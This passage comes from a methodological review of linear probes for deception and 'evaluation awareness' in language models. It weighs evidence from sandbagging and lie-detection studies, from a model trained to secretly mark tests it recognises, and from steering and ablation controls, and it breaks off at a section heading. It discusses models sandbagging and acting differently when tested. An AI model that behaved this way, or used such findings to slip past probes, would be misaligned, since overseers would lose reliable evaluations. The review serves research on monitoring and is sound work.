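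The paper's practical advice is better supported. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the specific kind of deception an organisation is worried about. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on artificial examples of each. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The gains are less certain than the averages suggest. A single probe chosen in advance raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721, and the larger figure of 0.797 comes from choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results.

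### When another model wrote the lie

An independent researcher tested how well deception probes transfer by training them on three of Apollo Research's datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging). The researcher used five small models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When the probes were tested on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 for every model. When they were tested on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging examples backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

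This doesn't refute Apollo Research's results, which came from a much larger model and from probes trained on instruction pairs. The datasets also look very different, since the role-play examples are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers. The high scores within each dataset are at least as interesting as the low scores across datasets, because Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses and the small models only read them. A probe on the 1-billion-parameter model still identified sandbagging almost perfectly (0.99 or higher), although that model was not sandbagging itself. Evidently, a probe can do very well on these datasets by using clues in the text, without access to the intentions of the model that wrote it.

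A stricter test would hold the text constant and vary only whether it is a lie. Al Zami and colleagues come close to this with one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four models. In that part, a model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and nearly all the lies deny knowledge the model has been shown to have. The benchmark's own instruction-pair probe scored 0.12 on Llama. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the answers well, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's strict threshold.

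Al Zami's group tried to do better with persona directions. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the average activations for each as the direction. After they added characters who falsely deny knowing things, the direction ranked these lies above honest replies more reliably, but it mostly detected the wording of a denial. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916 here. Llama had given the same reply, "I do not know the answer", 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. On those replies, the main persona directions did no better than random directions might.

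They then built a direction for knowledge instead of deception by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. It may partly reflect the kind of question, because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. A second version with more closely matched questions lowered that figure to 86% and still met all 11 criteria the researchers had fixed beforehand. Even so, when they set thresholds to flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

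## Do probes show that a model knows it is being tested?

A developer learns little from a deception test if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness", and worry that a model with this ability could hide dangerous capabilities during tests. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but counting these remarks can be a misleading way to measure evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned them less often without being asked (2.3% against 11.0%).

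Asking has its own problem, because the question itself hints at a test. Probes seem to avoid both difficulties. But if a probe separates test prompts from ordinary ones, that could mean any of three things:

- The prompt looks like a benchmark.
- The model encodes that it is in a test.
- The model acts on that information.

The first is a fact about the text, and most of the dispute is over whether probes have shown anything beyond it.

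### "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?"

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Their main training set contained 203 questions like the one above, each with the answers "Yes" and "No". They took the difference between the mean activations at the two answers as the probe's direction, much as Anthropic did for its defection probe. To score a new prompt, they averaged the probe's output over all its tokens.

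On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as coming from testing or deployment, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. Choosing the layer on the same dataset inflates the probe's result slightly. The probe also classified most prompts in three of four deception datasets as test-like, including all the insider-trading examples.

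Nguyen and colleagues mostly hedge. They write in their abstract that the results suggest that models "internally represent this distinction" and that safety tests "already appear artificial or inauthentic to models". *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a related workshop paper, is more cautious, saying in its abstract that the tests "might already appear artificial". But in the main paper's conclusion, Nguyen and colleagues write that the probes "reliably detect this evaluation awareness". They had also noticed that the probe gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

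### Are larger models more aware?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied the same training questions and test prompts to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), they report a "clear power-law scaling" with model size and say this "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models", but their experiments did not measure deception. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because the results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

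Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and found no such law. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as the models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 showed no steady trend, and the highest score overall, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Manek uses "evaluation awareness" only for information that separates SAD's two kinds of prompt, and writes that the layer where it is "most linearly recoverable" shifts with size. In one place, the workshop's abstract instead refers to the layer where it "is represented".

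The sign of the scores is a problem for the name "awareness". Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked every test prompt below every ordinary one would get a perfect score. Manek's direction points from "deployment" answers towards "evaluation" answers, but the reported AUROCs treat deployment prompts as the positive class. Taken literally, these results mean that ordinary requests scored as more evaluation-like than tests. Manek reasonably warns against reading the sign this way, because the direction comes from answer tokens and the scores from whole prompts. But ignoring the sign also removes a reason to call the direction "evaluation awareness", because we would expect tests to score higher if it meant "I am in a test".

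### User requests that look like exam questions

Test prompts usually look different from ordinary ones. Benchmarks are full of multiple-choice questions, while users write things like "write me a message to my landlord". Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context with four sets of prompts:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from three standard benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
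| **Casual format** | Opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning dataset | User requests |

A language model did the rewriting, and Devbunova removed any answers it had added. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the original user requests. The standard probe learned only from these two sets, in which format and context go together. A second, "paired" probe learned from all four. Both were logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures below are the percentages they classified as evaluation at layer 24:

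| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe's classifications followed the format almost perfectly. When Devbunova rewrote the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout more than to formal language. Results at other layers were similar.

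Devbunova tests only linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness. The study also doesn't test Nguyen and colleagues' probe, which was trained on "Yes" and "No" answers instead of benchmarks and chats. It shows that training a probe to tell benchmarks from chats produces a format detector, and that high accuracy on such data can't rule out that a probe is detecting format.

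Devbunova makes a stronger claim for the paired probe, writing that it "successfully learns the underlying concept". The evidence for this is weak. Both deployment sets came from the same collection of user requests and neither evaluation set did, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source. The dialogue openings are also a poor example of evaluation, as Devbunova partly acknowledges, because an opening line doesn't test anything without the question that follows it.

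The labels have a deeper problem, because a user request rewritten with four answer options looks like a test question, and a model could reasonably believe it was being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues asked models themselves to say which of Devbunova's prompts came from evaluations. The best AUROC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to chance because they relied on format. So a probe that follows format might still be detecting the model's guess that it is being tested, and we can't tell from the probe's score whether it is detecting that guess or only the format.

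### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Even without a format confound, a researcher has to choose words that tell the model it is in a test. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair surrounded the same task text. For each pair, Noël computed a direction as the difference of mean activations and scored it on SAD by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

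The table shows the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three rows use the same description of an evaluation, in which supervisors watch the session live. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Description of deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
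| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first description would conclude that larger models are more aware, and one who chose the third would conclude that they are less aware. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The trends reported by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within the range of these correlations.

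The wording seems to have a real effect, although correlations across only four models are normally too noisy to mean much. When Noël split the SAD prompts into random halves and calculated each pair's trend on both, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.78. Trends of both signs also appeared in two other model families, one with six sizes and the other with four.

The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. This makes sense because "a private everyday chat" and "an agent partway through a job" differ in many ways unrelated to testing, and each direction reflects some of those differences. But Noël's title slightly overstates the result. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and that shared part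 is a better candidate for a test direction than any single direction.

Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even under generous assumptions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models about transcripts instead of reading their activations, and it also averages answers over several differently worded questions.

### What does a meaningless direction score?

SAD is a weak test because its "testing" prompts are mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its "deployment" prompts are real user requests. Noël found that a classifier using only word counts separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues used baselines, such as prompt length, that were far too easy to beat.

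Noël adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to find out how well a direction would score if it carried no information about evaluation. Manek's direction averages the difference between two answers, *a* and *b*, over about 200 questions. The label-randomised control flips a coin for each question to decide which answer to subtract from which:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), where each *s*ᵢ is randomly 1 or −1

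The control keeps everything else the same, including the choice of the best layer. Noël compared it with Manek's published scores for four Qwen models, using two prompt formats because the released code contained both. The meaningless directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they scored higher than the real direction in both formats (0.220 and 0.203, against 0.190). No model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the control in both formats.

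A direction-randomised control replaces the direction with random vectors that change from layer to layer about as gradually as real directions do. Noël's directions scored below the average for this control in six of seven models, and below the average for the label-randomised control in three. Noël relies more on the label-randomised control. The random vectors are less similar across distant layers than real directions are, so they have more independent chances of a high score at some layer, which makes the real directions look worse by comparison.

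Noël also ran the comparison on refusal, using harmful and harmless requests. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering both refusal and evaluation awareness, only three scores were more than two standard deviations above the control. Word counts also separated the refusal prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, so the problem isn't limited to evaluation awareness. But the refusal probes had AUROCs near 1, which left little room to beat any control, and steering experiments show that refusal directions do affect behaviour. When a probe fails this control, its score is poor evidence that the direction represents the concept it is named after, though the direction may still encode something meaningful, as Noël also points out.

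### Do matched pairs answer the format objection?

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, which avoids the most obvious confounds. One might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layer in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

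This answers half of the objection, because both prompts in a pair have the same layout, so the probe can't have learned to detect multiple-choice layout from them. But Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, against real conversations with ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that these differ in topic, style and length. A probe can separate such different sets of prompts even if it didn't learn the difference between them in training. Heidari and colleagues argue that the matched training makes it unlikely that such features dominate the direction. Noël's results make this less reassuring, because the scores depended heavily on wording even though the task text in each pair was identical.

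Heidari and colleagues also compared their probes with random directions and concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. That comparison can show that a probe's direction separates the prompts better than a random one, but not that it detects tests rather than, say, the topics MASK covers. A better check would apply the matched probe to Devbunova's four sets, or to a new set in which test and non-test prompts have the same format and come from the same source.

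### A model that marks the tests it recognises

All these studies label a prompt by its source, which may not match how the model interprets it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They trained it mainly on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that behave this way.

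The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 14.8% of answers to real user conversations, and only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A probe that perfectly detected when this model recognised a test would therefore do badly if researchers scored it by the source of the prompts. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, so the symbol doesn't just follow format.

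Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict which answers would contain the symbol, using ten linear probes built on the original Qwen model. None did so reliably, including the one built from the same 16 matched pairs. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that these probes detect awareness, but it isn't conclusive. The additional training may have moved the relevant information to directions that probes of the original model miss, and an artificial symbol may not behave like natural recognition.

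### Does the model act on it?

Probe scores are a poor guide even to what models write about tests. In Manek's study, the small Llama model with the highest probe AUROC was right only 50.8% of the time when asked whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, and 40% of its responses were unusable. Heidari and colleagues had a language model rate how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the strongest correlation was no higher than random directions produced.

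Models' behaviour changes when researchers describe the situation differently, but this may not be due to awareness of a test. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since compliance fell even further when the situation was described as real, both additions may simply make models more careful.

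Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their probe's direction contributed to sandbagging. They told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge or be shut down, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. When they instead added a few sentences telling the model that it was now in deployment and needn't worry about a shutdown, it recovered 83% of the loss. They suggest that the model doesn't use the representation their probe found when it sandbags on these questions.

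## Do steering and ablation justify a stronger name?

Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion is plausible because networks often carry information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task where the information could not help.

The networks had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. One group learned only from pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A comparison group learned from the same number of ordinary pairs, in which tense varied. The researchers then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences. For one network design, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the first group and 82.9% accurate on the comparison group, where guessing gives 50%. Probes for whether subjects and objects were singular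 or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two groups.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task of deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. Networks with spare capacity evidently tend to retain information that the task doesn't require.

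### Removing a property from BERT

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should change what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the probe's directions from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too, repeating until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.
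4. Let BERT predict words from the edited activations.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy, because in this version of the test the input included the word itself.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
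|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode from BERT, but removing them did no harm. Removing part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech here.

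The phrase result applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers, BERT's predictions did get worse. BERT may therefore use this information in earlier layers and only retain it afterwards.

The researchers conclude that information about grammatical links is important for predicting words, but their evidence is much weaker than it looks. They removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, both removals left it with the same accuracy, 4.67%. By the researchers' own rule, that is no evidence that BERT uses this information.

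They also warn against drawing overly causal conclusions from the results, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can read and may also remove correlated properties. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) adds that INLP makes random changes to the activations, and proposes mean projection and LEACE as alternatives.

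### Necessary, sufficient and misnamed

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether adding the direction is sufficient to produce it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If the model stores the same information in two places, ablating one may change nothing. Steering can also produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

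Neither steering nor ablation shows that a direction has the right name. Suppose a model answers "Yes" or "No" to the question "Is this statement true?", and we add to its last layer the vector that its output step uses to score the word "Yes". The model will call more statements true, and ablating the same vector will make it call fewer statements true. We could then report that this "truth direction" is necessary and sufficient, even though it only raises the score of the word "Yes".

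A better test would also ask "Is this statement false?" Moving the model towards "true" should then produce more "No" answers, while a vector that only promotes the word "Yes" will still produce more "Yes" answers. The Othello interventions were likewise convincing because a general push towards some moves could not have changed the model's predictions to match each edited board.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

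Some successful interventions don't even use information that the model itself uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from another input. Their example is a tiny network that turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then outputs

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

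The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from *h*₃. *h*₁ has no effect on the output. *h*₂ would affect it if it were nonzero, but *h*₂ is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run with the input 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although we never changed *h*₃. The two runs differ in *h*₁, and because the direction is diagonal, the patch adds half of that difference to *h*₂. Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone would not have changed the output.

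Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John going shopping that breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that it does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for a single direction that, when patched, would make the model act as if the names were in the other order. They searched in both the hidden values inside one layer's MLP (a part of the layer that earlier research had found to matter little for this task) and the activation *h* that the layer passes on.

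The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Activation *h* |
|---|---|---|
| The best single direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that later steps don't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

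If the MLP carried the order of the names, patching the whole MLP should have worked too. Instead, this made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

The direction in *h* passed the same checks, so patching can also find directions that the model uses. Probes usually read *h*, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions because all later computation at that position has to go through *h*. Unlike these directions, probes are also not trained to change the output. However, a researcher who tries many probes and layers and keeps whichever changes the model's behaviour is selecting for an effect on the output.

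### Did the edit remove the property, and only that?

An ablation that changes nothing may have failed to remove the property, and one that does change behaviour may have damaged something else. Canby and colleagues use their separately trained probes to score each problem. Completeness is how thoroughly an edit changed the intended property, and selectivity is how little it changed another one. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity", the gap between real and random labels, is a different measure.)

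If an edit should make the subject plural and the separate probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. For selectivity, the researchers take the change in what another probe reads about a different noun, divide it by the largest change possible, and subtract the result from 1. They combine the two as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

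An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its low completeness also gives it a low reliability. An earlier version of the paper gives these scores for BERT's last layer:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes singular or plural) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep (switches one to the other) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (switches them using a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

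INLP, the method behind amnesic probing, has a completeness of only 0.33, while AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers, scores 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that INLP's low score may be partly due to the way completeness is measured, because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and the separate probes had never been trained on activations like the ones INLP produces.

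The ranking of methods also changes with the setting. The earlier version found that AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable in BERT's last three layers. The published version, which covers more models, concludes that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method, but a perfect score shows only that the separate probe decodes the intended value, and traces of the old value may remain.

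### Train the probe again

Many studies ablate only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can fail, using the example of an activation that stores the same value twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first entry, ablating its direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry. The model's behaviour collapses if its later layers read the first entry and stays the same if they read the second. Because *y* is still available in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

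Jiang tested this on small networks with five architectures and three tasks. The tasks were tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

The networks depended on the information, but removing one direction didn't show this on the first two tasks. They lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy, which would normally suggest that they weren't using the information. When Jiang used INLP to remove many directions, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

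Jiang argues that a large drop after removing a single direction can't establish necessity either. That is correct, but if removing random directions doesn't cause a similar drop, the result still shows that later layers use that direction, even if the model could have used another copy of the information.

Removing many directions has limits too. In one of Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions from a network trained on the odd-or-even task lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task well. It may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. In larger pretrained models, removing 256 directions reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

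### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can also mix components the model uses with components it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features and was trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

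The probe was the general truth direction from *Truth is Universal*, and the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements after an instruction to deceive. The researchers ranked the features in two ways:

- **By the probe**, using |*w*·*d*|, where *w* is the probe's direction and *d* the feature's.
- **By the model**, using how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the gap between the scores for "True" and "False".

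The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200. This is far more than chance (0.6 features out of 100) but still a small minority. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
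| Highest in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model's ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by probe weight and how strongly they activate | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that the probe weights most had a large effect on the probe but a fairly small one on the model. But the title suggests more than the experiment shows, because the probe's direction does affect behaviour. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and removing 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's score had almost the same effect. As Tiwari and colleagues say, the failure is specific to ranking features by the probe's weights alone.

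The features at the top of the model's own ranking changed only 5.4% of answers, so that ranking is a poor guide to what the model uses. The overlap of 11% to 14% is therefore also an imperfect measure of the overlap between what the probe reads and what drives behaviour.

We also doubt that the changes in behaviour are about truth. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most of the possible changes were from "True" to "False". Removing the features changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. We would expect similar results if the features simply made the model more likely to answer "True".

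### Controls for an intervention

Each of these failures suggests a control, and some audit tools now run several of them together.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions | Any edit of this size would have the same effect |
| Directions for other concepts, made orthogonal to the tested one | Any meaningful direction would have the same effect |
| The same direction at a distant layer | The edit pushes the output directly, wherever it is applied |
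| Several strengths, and the opposite sign | The effect comes from breaking the model |
| Unrelated tasks, fluency and other properties | The edit damages more than its target |
| A new probe after ablation | The property is still there |

**Random directions** should match the tested one in how much the activations vary along them, as well as in length. Jiang found a probe direction in a pretrained model along which the activations varied no more than along a random direction. Ablating it removed almost nothing, so the effect on behaviour (0.02%) was weak evidence about whether the model used the information. Jiang therefore also compared probe directions with random ones along which the activations varied about as much.

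Testing an orthogonal direction may add little to testing a random one, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. A harder test takes the direction for another concept, such as politeness, and subtracts its component along the proposed refusal direction. If steering with or ablating the resulting direction changes refusal just as much as doing so with the proposed one, "refusal direction" is too specific a name.

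**The wrong layer** should be a distant one, since neighbouring layers often hold similar information. The right layer isn't necessarily the one where the probe works best. In Jiang's tests of Pythia-160M on nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

In a **dose-response check**, a stronger edit should have a larger effect, at least until the model's output breaks down, and reversing a steering vector should reverse the effect. An irregular curve is a reason to look more closely. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the shared features, the share of answers that changed rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. They found that the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

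Side effects are easy to miss if the check is too lenient. Tiwari and colleagues counted an output as coherent if it was "True" or "False", and every intervention scored 100%, but so would a model that answered "False" to everything. They sensibly also measured how much the probabilities of all possible next words changed, and found that the change was small.

### Which names does an intervention earn?

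Suppose that steering along a direction at one layer makes a model refuse more, that the effect grows with the strength of the edit, and that steering along control directions has much less effect. These results justify the name "a direction that increases refusal on these prompts". Suppose also that removing the linearly readable information about refusal at that layer makes the model refuse less, that a new probe can no longer find the information, and that the model keeps its other abilities. Then we can say that the model relies on this information, and it would be reasonable to shorten this to "the model represents refusal and uses it".

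Calling a direction "the refusal mechanism" would still be too strong when it is one of many that increase refusal. Joshi and colleagues add that an effect on the tested prompts doesn't justify a claim about new kinds of jailbreak.

Calling a direction "refusal" also requires evidence that these controls don't provide. A direction that makes the model say "No" could pass all these controls if every test prompt is a request, so the researcher also needs prompts where "No" is a helpful answer. The truth direction in Gemma needs a similar test, with questions where answering "False" affirms the statement. Until someone runs that test, the results only justify calling the direction "a direction that affects whether Gemma answers 'True'".

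## Which study designs keep a label from being chosen after the results?

Controls for steering and ablation are less useful if a researcher decides which ones count after seeing which ones the direction passes. The same is true of nearly every step in a probing study, because each choice made after seeing the results is another chance to get a result that fits the intended label.

### Choices that change the result

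| Choice | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Layer | On the same answers, one deception probe did much better at layer 22 than at layer 4 |
| Token position | Activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of a request, but by refusal at the end of the chat template |
| Averaging over tokens | A deception probe ranked examples backwards with one rule and slightly better than chance with another |
| Threshold | A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC missed many harmful requests at its old boundary |
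| Sign | A probe that ranks everything backwards looks perfect if the researcher counts only the distance from 0.5 |
| Test sets | Of two monitors for attacks on audio deepfake detectors, one did better against untouched recordings (0.987 to 0.823) and the other against harmlessly processed ones (0.920 to 0.851) |

The averaging example comes from the independent researcher whose role-play probes had ranked Apollo Research's sandbagging examples backwards. In a 2026 follow-up, the researcher compared probes that average activations over the whole response with probes that average over its last four tokens. The test responses came in two versions, the original text and a fixed sentence that stated the same answer. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B on 912 examples:

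| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Averaging over the whole response would suggest that the probe inverts on sandbagging and that simplifying the text helps, while using only the last four tokens would suggest that the probe transfers weakly and that simplifying the text hurts. The researcher had picked the four-token window on a different Llama model and fixed the analysis before running this test, so the contrast isn't just a chance finding. Neither rule produced a usable detector, and a score based only on which question set each example came from reached 0.946.

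Free choices can also produce a respectable score from nothing. Suppose a probe's scores are pure noise and the test set has 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.058

If a researcher tries 20 layers, each with the last token and with an average over all tokens, and reports the best of the 40 results, that score will be about 0.63 on average. Choosing the sign afterwards as well raises this to about 0.64. The calculation treats the 40 results as independent, but neighbouring layers hold similar information, so the real inflation would be smaller. Scoring the chosen setup on examples that played no part in these choices would bring the average back to 0.5.

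Testing a probe on new examples of the same kind corrects its score but doesn't show whether its label is right. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined "HARKing", for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe presenting an explanation that came from the data as if it had come first. In a probing study, the hypothesis is often the label. Suppose a deception probe works on role-play and bluffing but fails on sandbagging. Its builder could rename it a "social deception" probe and say that sandbagging is something else. The new label may be right, but the results that suggested it can't also be used to test it.

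None of this requires dishonesty. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the "garden of forking paths" argument that even a single test can still give an invalid p-value if the data influenced the choice of test. One response is a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports the whole range of results. Noël's 36 ways of announcing a test amount to a small multiverse for prompt wording. But listing the obvious choices may not be enough. In a 2022 study that compared the work of many independent teams, the differences the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

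### Four explanations, with predictions

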